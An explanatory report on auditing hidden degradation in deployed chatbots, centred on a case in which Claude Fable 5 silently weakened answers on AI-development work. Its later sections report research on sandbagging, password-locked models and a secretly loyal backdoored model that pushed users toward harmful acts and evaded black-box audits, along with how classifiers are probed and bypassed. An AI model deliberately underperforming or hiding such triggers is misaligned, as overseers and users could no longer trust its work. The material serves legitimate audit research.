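# Access to system prompts, filters and fine-tuning records for auditing hidden AI degradation

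## How a deployed AI system is put together and what auditors can see

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training on text. Together, the weights turn an input into a reply, one fragment of a word at a time. The software controls which requests reach the model and in what form, and it can withhold or replace the model's replies.

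A provider can change how the whole system behaves by changing any one of these parts. Providers sometimes make answers worse on purpose for certain subjects or customers, often for a stated safety reason and with a message to the user. If the user isn't told at the point of use that the answer is worse than the system could give, this is hidden degradation. An auditor, such as a regulator, a contracted firm or an academic, can look for it by testing the answers or by asking for the provider's records of its settings. What an auditor could find by either method depends on which part of the system does what.

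### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer pastes a page of network code into a chatbot and asks why the code crashes. Systems differ in the order of the steps that follow, and some skip a few.

Her request first reaches an input filter. A filter is a classifier or rule outside the main model that inspects requests or answers and can block, alter or reroute them. A classifier is usually a smaller trained model that scores how likely a text is to belong to some category, and an engineer sets the score above which the filter acts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and for work that would speed up frontier AI development. The provider controls these filters and can change them quickly. Anthropic published the card on June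 9 and revised it on June 11 because it had changed what happens when one of the classifiers is triggered. If the filter lets the programmer's request through, she sees no sign that it exists. It may also stop her request by mistake. Anthropic wrote that it had put coverage ahead of precision in order to launch sooner.

Instead of refusing a flagged request, the routing software can send it to a different, usually weaker, model, which is called a fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged Fable 5 request goes to the most recent Claude Opus model, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. The API (the interface other programs use to send requests) blocks flagged Fable 5 requests by default and returns a reason. Developers can opt in to automatic fallback, and the response then includes a record of the switch.

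Whether users can tell that a different model has answered them can depend on which product they are using. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors route high-risk traffic away from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. The responding model appeared in API logs, and an early version of the command-line tool showed a notice, with other clients to follow within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company said it still planned to add notices to its other Codex products. A programmer using one of those products at the time could have received the weaker model's answer without being notified on screen. OpenAI also ran some of these checks on whole accounts, and an affected customer could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a verification programme. For the API, OpenAI describes safeguards that act once suspicious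 traffic passes a defined threshold, so whoever sets the threshold decides how much suspicious traffic leads to a customer losing access to the model.

Next the software assembles the text that the model will read. It places the system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider or deployer, before the programmer's question. The user usually doesn't see these instructions, and there may be several layers of them. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a chain in which the software adds stored preferences to the user's words, and developer instructions or platform rules can then influence the result. Each layer belongs to whoever wrote it, and an edit can take effect within hours.

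OpenAI relied on the speed of system prompt edits in April 2025, when an update to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Users could see the old and new prompts only because somebody had extracted them with a trick question. The programmer Simon Willison published the comparison, which showed that the earlier version included the instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". He also quoted an OpenAI employee who attributed the problem to the system message. OpenAI's fuller account, days later, attributed it mainly to training. Both causes may have contributed, and someone who had only the flattering answers could not have told them apart.

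The system also passes the model non-text settings, including a length limit, the amount of randomness in word choice, and reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before replying. Lower effort saves money but tends to hurt performance on hard questions. More effort doesn't always help, though. Anthropic corrected its June card to record that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max". The company running the computers can also store the model's weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), which saves memory but may reduce quality. Such settings can change in minutes. An API customer can often choose the effort level, while a user of a consumer app might notice only that answers are faster and less detailed.

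The model then generates a reply, and an output filter checks it before the user sees it or while the text is still appearing. The provider or deployer also controls this filter and can retune it as fast as the first one. The programmer will notice if an answer breaks off halfway, but she is much less likely to notice that a fluent answer has lost something useful.

### Changing the model itself

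Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A bank might fine-tune a general model on two thousand of its own support conversations. Each example shifts the model's weights slightly towards the reply the bank wanted, until the model answers in the bank's style without being instructed to. If the examples on one subject were all vague, the model would tend to give vague answers on that subject.

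Large providers fine-tune their models repeatedly, and in more than one way. OpenAI says it first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by other models, then runs reinforcement learning. In that second stage, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The relative weights of those signals shape the model's behaviour. By May 2, 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates of GPT‑4o in under a year. The faulty April update had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Preparing such an update takes far longer than editing a prompt, although this one reached all its users within two days. OpenAI conceded that it had not proactively announced the update and that its release notes had contained too little about the changes.

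An adapter is a small set of added weights that an operator can switch on or off at run time. It is made by a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and, in the most common design, leaves the original weights unchanged. For example, one block of weights might be a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million in all. Its adapter could consist of two thin grids, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W. For an input x, the model computes Wx with the adapter off and Wx + BAx with it on. Because adapters are so small, a host can keep dozens of them beside one model and choose among them for each request. It could load a contract-drafting adapter for a law firm's account, for instance, and none for anybody else. The account is then the trigger, the condition under which the system behaves differently, and the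 answer does not show that the account affected it.

Steering vectors leave even less evidence. A steering vector is a direction that an operator adds to a model's activations at run time to shift its behaviour. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a text, and they represent the text so far. To build a steering vector for formality, an engineer runs the model on a batch of formal sentences and a batch of casual ones, averages the activations for each batch, and subtracts the casual average from the formal one. The difference is the steering vector, v. Replacing the activations h with h + αv makes replies more formal when α is positive and more casual when it is negative. The operator can set α separately for each request, and the weights file doesn't change. Anthropic at first listed steering vectors among the unannounced limits on some Fable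 5 requests, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company reversed this plan within 48 hours.

A company can therefore sell one set of weights as two products, as Anthropic does openly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes them as "sharing identical model weights". Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity and is directly available only to vetted people and organisations. Two such products can perform very differently. For the June pair, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they did. An auditor with only a complete copy of the weights would find a single model.

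### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the usual terms for levels of auditor access. With black-box access, the auditor can write inputs and analyse the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model and examine its weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would change if some internal number changed). "Grey-box" access covers a range of partial arrangements between the two. In the most generous of these, the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly, for example through an interface on the developer's servers, but cannot copy the weights.

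Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and deployed the system. Casper and colleagues list methods, source code, documentation, training settings, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations. White-box access includes everything that black-box access allows, but outside-the-box access does not necessarily include either. An auditor with only outside-the-box access may be unable to query the system, even after reading every document. Access to the weights alone does not let an auditor inspect the training data.

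Some writers define these kinds of access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access, so a reader has to check what "white-box audit" means in each source. The same paper argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because even this weakest form of access to the trained model gives concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that auditors should also have the other kinds of access, partly because a black-box tester cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

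Configuration records are the stored system prompts, filter settings, routing rules and run-time settings of a deployed system. Casper and colleagues do not list system prompts separately, but their entry for "deployment details" covers them. The table shows where these and the other records an auditor might request fit.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
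| System prompts, current and past | The instructions that preceded users' messages | Outside-the-box |
| Filter settings | Categories, thresholds, and the action each one sets off | Outside-the-box |
| Routing rules | Which model answers which requests or accounts | Outside-the-box |
| Run-time settings | Reasoning effort, precision, and which adapter or steering vector was on | Outside-the-box |
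| Fine-tuning data and training records | The examples and reward signals behind a change in the weights | Outside-the-box |
| Change logs | Who altered what, and when | Outside-the-box |
| Internal test results | What the provider already knew about a component's effect | Outside-the-box |
| Adapter weights and steering vectors | The added numbers themselves, open to direct experiment | White-box |
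| Replies to the auditor's own prompts | How the system behaved for that account on that day | Black-box |

Most of the evidence in the table is outside-the-box, and none of the configuration records requires access to the weights. A provider can show an auditor a system prompt, which is one or more pages of text, and a threshold, which is a number, without sharing the weights, whose theft would harm it most. The records still need careful handling, because Neumann and Singh warn that publishing safety-related prompts could help people write attacks tailored to them. The records also vary in quality. Casper and colleagues note that a "model card", a short summary of a model, is less informative than comprehensive documentation from training and testing.

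### Who holds the records

One company may do everything described so far, or several may share it. Neumann and Singh give the example of a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a client's developer adds guardrails and specialist knowledge. Typically, each sees only the components it manages and none sees the whole system. A component that looks like a single unit from outside can also have several parts. A content-moderation service, for example, may contain a model, further filters, a queue for human review and customer settings. Publishing the model's weights would only partly help, because the software around an open model can remain closed.

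A model's faults can depend on its host, even when the weights are the same. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an engineering blog post, notes that Amazon's Bedrock service runs Anthropic's models on Amazon's own hardware, and that two of the three bugs Anthropic described in a September 2025 post-mortem never reached Bedrock. Customers of Bedrock and of Anthropic's own service were therefore using the same weights with different faults. The post also mentions Brightwave, a company whose router can send a request for the same Claude Sonnet model to Anthropic, Bedrock or Google's Vertex. If a Brightwave user complained about a poor answer, an auditor would probably need Brightwave's log to learn which host had produced it, that host's records for the run-time settings, and Anthropic's records for the fine-tuning.

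## What hidden degradation is, and the Claude Fable 5 case

A chatbot's answer is a case of hidden degradation when four conditions hold. The provider or deployer treats certain topics, users, accounts or dates differently from the rest. The answer is worse than the system could have given. Nobody tells the user this at the point of use. The shortfall results from a choice by the provider or deployer rather than an accident.

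In the example of the programmer with the crashing network code, all four conditions would hold if her provider lowered the reasoning effort for networking questions from accounts in one country and showed no notice. If it lowered the effort for every question from every customer to save money, she could fairly complain about the quality, but the provider would not have singled her out.

The user never sees the better answer, so "what the system could have given" needs a baseline. The most workable baseline is the answer the same product would give to the same request with the intervention switched off. By this standard, ordinary price tiers don't count as hidden degradation. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes advanced capabilities moving behind higher-cost plans, but a customer on a cheaper plan still gets what she was promised if the plan's model answers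 as well as it can. Replies also vary from run to run, so one bad answer is weak evidence, and the comparison has to use averages over many runs. The provider can switch the intervention off and rerun the questions, which an outsider usually can't do.

### What the definition leaves out

A refusal is selective, deliberate and less useful than an answer, but the user can see it and go elsewhere. The same is true of an announced fallback, such as the one in Anthropic's apps. When OpenAI rerouted GPT-5.3-Codex traffic in products that had no notice yet, the affected customers were getting hidden degradation. The same routing rule became an announced fallback once a notice appeared. Some notices are easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the coding tool Claude Code recorded a switch of model in a separate log event and not in the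 text of the answer. A user who reads only the answers has had no notice of that switch, though one who reads the logs arguably has.

Accidents are harder to tell from deliberate choices, because users can experience both in the same way. OpenAI did not set out to make GPT‑4o flatter people in April 2025, and the infrastructure bugs in Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem were also unintended. Some declines may not be real. Axios notes that users' expectations rise over time and flaws become more noticeable, which it calls habituation. Users who complain that a company has "nerfed" its model could be describing a deliberate limit, a fault, or their own higher standards. A dated record of the company's changes could help distinguish between these.

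Slanted content is a different complaint from degradation, more about an answer's direction than its quality. A deployer could instruct a shopping assistant to recommend the house brand, and the assistant might do so with all its ability. An answer can also be both slanted and worse than the assistant could give, for example if it leaves out known safety problems with the house brand. An auditor can score the loss of quality in coding or mathematics, but there may be no agreed scale for a contested political question, which makes the definition of degradation less useful there.

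A model can also underperform on its own initiative. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging and mostly study it in capability tests. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) credits van der Weij and colleagues with formalising the idea for capability evaluations. It also describes later work with "password-locked" models, which researchers build to suppress an ability so that they can study how to detect and recover it. Anthropic reported something close to spontaneous sandbagging in its June card. A version of the model without its harmlessness safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, which Anthropic judged did not significantly affect its conclusions. Apparently nobody had told the model to do this, so it falls outside the definition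 of hidden degradation, which would cover a company that sold a password-locked model and gave the password only to favoured customers.

Sandbagging and hidden degradation are both hard to detect without a baseline. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that the baseline for sandbagging is the model's capability, which may be unknown. Its experiment avoids this problem by using a harmless test under two conditions. The model sees either the task alone or the task with a note claiming that this is a dangerous-capability evaluation and that versions scoring above a ceiling will have the capability removed. A question counts as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and a second model, after reading the whole transcript, including the reasoning, finds that the first model gave the wrong answer deliberately. This works when the model intends to answer wrongly and says so in its reasoning. A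 steering vector that the provider adds may weaken an answer without leaving any such statement.

Commentators often called the Fable 5 case sandbagging anyway, so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether a company or a model made the decision.

### The fourth safeguard

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In its launch post, the company named three areas covered by its new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training on its outputs). Requests flagged in these areas would go to Claude Opus 4.8, and users would "be informed whenever this occurs". Anthropic added that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards.

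Section 1.5 of the system card, which Anthropic published the same day, described another safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a blog post from the following day, reproduces the original passage in full. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would limit Fable 5's effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". It also wrote that users would not see the safeguard at work and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model.

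With any of these methods, the user would receive an ordinary reply under the Fable 5 name. Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads, so the user's copy of her message no longer matches the model's input. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning produces adapters. Anthropic introduced its list of methods with "such as", so the list may not be complete, and it did not specify in that passage which method applied to which requests or how much worse the answers would be. It did say that it expected minimal effects on anything other than frontier LLM development, and that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

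Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Those organisations could still have had a large share of their requests affected. If they accounted for nearly all the affected requests and otherwise sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30 percent of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1) would have received weakened answers. If they were ten times as active as the average customer, the share would be at least 3 percent. The estimate came from Anthropic alone, and it does not separate the requests the safeguard was meant for from those it caught by mistake.

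The policy meets all four conditions. It also made the launch post's performance claim slightly wrong. A session in which Fable 5 quietly gave a weakened answer about training infrastructure would have counted among the 95 percent with no fallback, where performance supposedly matched Mythos 5's. The error involved a small share of traffic, but a customer doing that kind of work had no way to know it applied to her.

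### Backlash, apology and a rewritten card

People learned of the safeguard from a passage in the 319-page card. Willison (2026) linked on June 10 to a post by Jonathon Ready, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, which had highlighted the passage. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also traces the outcry to a statement on page 13. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

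In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported criticism from groups that often disagree with each other, including open-source researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, mocked a model that would help with Alzheimer's research but not with the AI part of it. Goldman also recalled earlier complaints about quiet changes to Claude Code.

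Anthropic apologised on June 10, about a day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. This resolved the secrecy but not the dispute over whether Anthropic should restrict such work at all. Willison welcomed the change but wrote that dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, praised the speed of the change in a note added on June 11 to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, but said it did not fully repair the trust Anthropic had broken.

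On June 11 Anthropic also replaced the passage in the card. The new section 1.5 describes a classifier that triggers fallback and no longer includes the three methods or the traffic estimate. A changelog at the front discloses the rewrite and records that Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models running under the earlier safeguards because the footnote was no longer relevant. Readers of the current card can therefore learn that an earlier safeguard existed, but they must rely on other people's quotations for the wording of the policy that applied to customers on launch day.

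Anthropic kept one passage about the original safeguard, in section 7.6, part of the chapter on model welfare (the question of whether a model's own states might matter morally). It confirms that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that Anthropic launched it. Some press accounts described it only as a plan; The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, for example, said that Anthropic "had planned to" degrade performance. Section 7.6 also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic responded by tracking distress in the model's behaviour and with internal probes, which read a particular state from the model's activations. With the launched version, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the safeguard.

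The section also suggests that weakening a model on one subject at run time can have side effects, since the first attempts disrupted its reasoning in ways that Anthropic could observe. The later finding of no extra distress does not show how much worse the answers were, or whether the weakening stayed within its intended subject. Anthropic may well have measured both, but section 7.6 gives no figures for either. It does mention that staff gave Claude models internal documentation on the safeguards while interviewing them about it. Such documentation is outside-the-box evidence that an auditor would want to read.

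### Why Anthropic did it, and why it did it silently

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the work. First, recent models had become able to speed up their own development, and the company worried about accelerating rivals that were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It acknowledged that it was unsure how severe this risk was. Second, Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms mostly restrain people who intend to follow them. A technical limit would also restrict those "most willing to violate these terms". Understanding AI interpreted this as a concern about rivals in China especially.

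Neither reason explains why the safeguards were silent, since a visible block would also slow a rival down. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggested an explanation before Anthropic had offered one. A notice that a request has tripped a classifier helps anyone trying to get past it, because they can reword the request and try again until the notice stops appearing. The post cites a method from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that automates this search. Without the notice, they would have to judge whether each answer was slightly worse than it should be, which is slow and error-prone.

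Anthropic then made much the same argument in the statement that Willison quotes. It argued that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so the company could ship sooner "with very few false positives", meaning the classifier would flag very few innocent requests. The reasoning is coherent, because a provider has to draw a wider boundary if attackers can see where it lies, and a wider boundary catches more innocent people. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it told Goldman to expect more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

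How much protection the silence added is much less certain, because neither Anthropic nor its critics published a measurement. One commenter under the *Thoughts* post argued that a well-funded lab would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, so the secrecy would work mainly on ordinary users. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the full-strength model could tell so easily. The post's own footnote raises a harder problem. If silence is the stronger defence, it is odd that Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous. Most likely, Anthropic chose silence more to launch on time than because the subject required it. It had tested the visible safeguards extensively against attacks, including an external bug bounty of over 1,000 hours for the classifiers, and its statement implies that a visible version of the fourth safeguard would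 have needed more time.

### The objections

The most practical objection is that users can't report false positives they don't know about. Users who hit a visible block can complain, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits such complaints with making Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. With a hidden safeguard, the claim of very few false positives would have rested on Anthropic's own checks, with no outside complaints to correct it. The post adds that the safeguard could have grown in scope without outsiders being able to distinguish this from a general decline in quality.

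The safeguard's scope was unclear from the first day. The three examples in the card are fairly specific, but a great deal of ordinary machine-learning work uses the same code and ideas. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, complained that the safeguard affected its work on GPU inference (running finished models efficiently on specialised chips). The *Thoughts* post found the line between frontier development and other AI research extremely blurry, if it exists at all. It also found that the ban on competing products in the consumer terms, which the safeguard was partly meant to enforce, could cover any kind of AI research.

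Safety research is close to the kind of work the safeguard targets. People who study how to train safer models, or who examine models' internal workings, write training code and rely heavily on coding assistants. The post's writer had asked friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their own projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own professional field. If Anthropic's estimate was right, most of these people would never have received a weakened answer, but they still lost some or all use of the model because they could not rule this out. That loss mattered for a company whose stated worry was insufficient safeguards elsewhere, though nobody has measured how much research it delayed.

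Hidden degradation also makes published scores harder to check independently. A commenter on the post observed that if outsiders measured a lower score than Anthropic had published, the company could reply that its safeguards had weakened the model in that session. Without a record of which sessions were affected, nobody outside the company could confirm or refute that.

Some of the criticism went further than the evidence. Many people called the policy sabotage, and mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* described a model that would "silently sabotage its own performance". The original passage describes weaker help and does not mention planting errors in a user's work. Lambert warned of a model that covertly manipulates a workplace, but was careful to call this a possible next step that Anthropic had not taken. Still, a user who is given a poor design for a training system and believes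 it is the model's best may lose weeks to it, whatever the intention.

### A published policy with hidden instances

The case is hard to fit to the definition because Anthropic published the policy. Anyone could read on page 13 that the company would weaken some answers, on roughly which subjects and how often. As another commenter on the *Thoughts* post noted, Anthropic could probably have kept the policy secret, since the replies would still have looked helpful. On one view, a company that announces a limit in its own documentation has not hidden it.

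That view confuses knowing that a policy exists with knowing whether it affected a particular answer. A researcher who had read the whole card might still receive a mediocre plan for a training pipeline. The plan might be the best Fable 5 could do, she might have put her question badly, or the safeguard might have weakened the answer. She would know from page 13 that the last explanation was possible, but not whether it was true, so she couldn't tell whether to rephrase the question, switch to another model or give up on the approach. With notice at the point of use, she would know whether the safeguard had weakened the answer, which is why the definition requires notice there.

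The disclosure was also incomplete. A customer who read only the launch post saw a list of three areas and a promise that she would be informed. The promise applied only to those three, but she had no reason to suspect a fourth area that worked differently.

Publishing the policy still helped a great deal, because it gave critics something definite to object to, and Anthropic reversed course about a day later. If the company had published nothing, the same safeguard might have run for months. An auditor should therefore treat an unpublished policy as worse, but still count a published policy as hidden degradation if its individual uses are hidden. When the policy is published, the auditor knows the safeguard exists and can ask for the classifier's settings, the log of flagged requests and the tests of what the intervention did.

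### Whether anyone detected it from the outside

No published test is known to have caught the silent safeguard. The closest to a claimed detection came from SemiAnalysis on launch day. *Researchers Are Furious Over Anthropic’s Hidden AI Limits* (2026) quotes the firm as saying it was "already seeing" the model's moderation filters act on its GPU work, but the firm gave no test or comparison. A filter that users can see acting is also more likely to have been one of the announced ones, which many users found oversensitive. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mentions researchers' worry that they had spent money on a model that didn't do what they expected, which is reasonable but not a measurement.

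Professional testers also evaluated the model in those same days. Kilo, a company that sells coding tools, ran its benchmark suite on June 9, and several independent organisations ran tests around the launch. They reported refusals and visible rerouting to Opus 4.8.

This is weak evidence that output tests could never have found the safeguard. It was live for three days at most, because the US government ordered Fable 5 offline on June 12, and the model returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier. Few people would have had time to design a study. General benchmarks were also poorly suited to detecting the safeguard, since it targeted a narrow kind of work that most of them barely cover. And as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes, outsiders could not test Mythos 5 independently, so they could not compare Fable 5 with the obvious unrestricted version.

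One user's experience after the reversal suggests that hidden degradation would have been hard to detect from the output alone. He wrote under the *Thoughts* post that he had asked Fable 5 to check some possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint and saw a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over. The work was good, and he said he would not have known about the switch without the notice.

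## Why testing outputs alone can miss it

That user had one answer to judge. An auditor can collect thousands, score them and compare averages, but even that might not be enough. The general reason, according to Casper and colleagues, is that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave on queries nobody sent. A tester can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but clean results cover only the inputs she tried.

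For hidden degradation, the argument depends on five more specific premises. The trigger may be rare or unknown. A weaker answer may look like an ordinary mistake. The auditor may have no undegraded version to compare with. The system she tests may differ from the one users get, and the provider may recognise her account. Each premise is true in some cases, and each has a good objection.

### The trigger may be rare or unknown

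Anthropic estimates that its silent safeguard affects 0.03 percent of traffic. At that rate, an auditor sending a random sample of ordinary requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, because the probability that n requests all miss it is 0.9997ⁿ. Those 10,000 requests would produce three weakened answers on average, and nothing would distinguish them from the rest.

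Comparing average success rates over all traffic is impractical when the safeguard affects so few requests. If it cut the success rate from 80 to 70 percent on those requests, the overall average would fall by 0.003 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 2.8 billion requests with the safeguard on and as many with it off.

A competent auditor would choose a suspicious topic and write questions about it rather than sample at random. She can often guess which topics a provider might degrade from its commercial interests or terms of use, and in the Fable 5 case Anthropic had published the topic. The number of questions she needs then depends on how large a drop she wants to detect.

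A standard formula gives the number of tasks she needs in each arm, meaning each of the two groups she compares:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. z₁ is 1.96 if she accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and z₂ is 0.84 if she wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For 80 against 70 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples this number, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

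If she tests 100 candidate topics at the 5 percent level, she should expect about five false alarms even if the provider has done nothing. The simplest correction divides 5 percent by 100, which raises z₁ to 3.48 and the required sample to about 690 tasks per arm for every topic.

| What the auditor wants to find | Tasks per arm | Tasks in all |
|---|---|---|
| A drop from 80 to 70 percent on one known topic | 290 | 580 |
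| A drop from 80 to 75 percent on one known topic | 1,090 | 2,180 |
| A drop from 80 to 70 percent on any of 100 topics | 690 per topic | 138,000 |
| The same drop on 0.03 percent of unsorted traffic | 2.8 billion | 5.6 billion |

Checking 100 candidate topics takes 138,000 tasks, about 240 times as many as testing one known topic. An auditor with good automatic grading might manage that many short questions, but hardly that many programming projects. She could instead screen every topic at the ordinary 5 percent significance level, which takes 58,000 tasks, and retest only those that fail. A real drop would then have to show up in both tests, and with 80 percent power in each, the chance of catching it falls to 64 percent.

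These figures assume separate tasks in each arm, so they can be too high. She can use fewer tasks by running the same ones both ways. If the two versions disagree on a fifth of the tasks, about 155 are enough to detect the ten-point drop. A severe drop, from 80 to 40 percent, takes only about 20 tasks per arm. But she may know the topic without knowing exactly what triggers the degradation. If the provider's classifier flags only half of her questions, a ten-point drop shrinks to five points on average, and she needs 1,090 tasks per arm instead of 290.

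In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, to secretly favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user towards extreme and harmful acts. Otherwise it behaved as a normal assistant. The three main models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, showed the behaviour in about 70 percent of conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations that didn't, and at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

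Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from the outside at five levels of knowledge. At level 1, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2 that they can have secret loyalties. At level 3, the auditor also knew the condition that triggered the behaviour. At level 4, the auditor knew the politician's name instead of the condition, and at level 5 knew both. At each level they tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly, writing the opening of its answer, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation too. They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level.

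At levels 1 to 3, no answer revealed the loyalty in any of the 105 combinations tested, including those with four further variants of the 7-billion model. A single result of zero out of 30 would be weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true rate of almost 10 percent, but the repeated zeros make the finding stronger. Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a model, also could not reliably separate trained from untrained models at these levels. The level 3 result is the most surprising, because the auditors knew the condition and still found nothing. At level 4, detection rates ranged from zero to 17 percent, depending on the model and the technique.

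Even with full knowledge at level 5, Petri's results didn't settle whether a model had been trained to be loyal. Petri brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three main models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training, apparently because a weak model goes along with many things. Swapping in other politicians' names helped confirm whom the 7-billion-parameter model favoured. With the five fixed techniques, that model showed the behaviour in 18 percent of answers when the prompts named the politician it was trained to favour, and in 4 to 8 percent when they named any of four alternatives.

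An auditor without that knowledge could pair every plausible condition with every plausible beneficiary and audit each pair. With fifty of each, she would have 2,500 pairs, and testing each pair with 20 conversations would take 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger say such a brute-force search requires too much computation for even a moderately broad set of guesses.

Reading the training data took far less effort. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each of three training sets, in which 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percent of the examples taught the loyalty. Of the conversations it rated most concerning, five of seven, three of five and one of three, respectively, were loyalty examples. These counts are small, and the loyalty examples were blatant enough to be easy to notice. Someone who wanted to hide a loyalty could write training data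 that looks more innocent.

The experiment only partly applies to hidden degradation. Degradation should be harder to recognise than encouragement of violence, because a degraded answer may look fine. It may also be easier to trigger, since a filter for chip design would act on fairly ordinary engineering questions, while the loyalty in the experiment needed an extreme user, a particular politician and the right kind of conversation.

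### A weaker answer can look like an ordinary mistake

Models often make mistakes, and those of a deliberately weakened model can look ordinary. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could tell deliberately weakened models from honest ones. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, split into two teams, and the red team prepared five models. Two were password-locked, so they performed below their ability unless the input contained a hidden signal. The other three were honest, but two of those had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language.

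A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tests. They had the weights and could read and change the system prompts, but the rules barred them from seeing the training data or learning how the red team had made the models. They had 160 person-hours in the first phase and relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts.

They classified one model out of five correctly. They gave all three honest models at least a 90 percent chance of underperforming, and they wrote that the only model fit to deploy was Cedar, one of the two locked ones. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the scoring rules rewarded high figures.)

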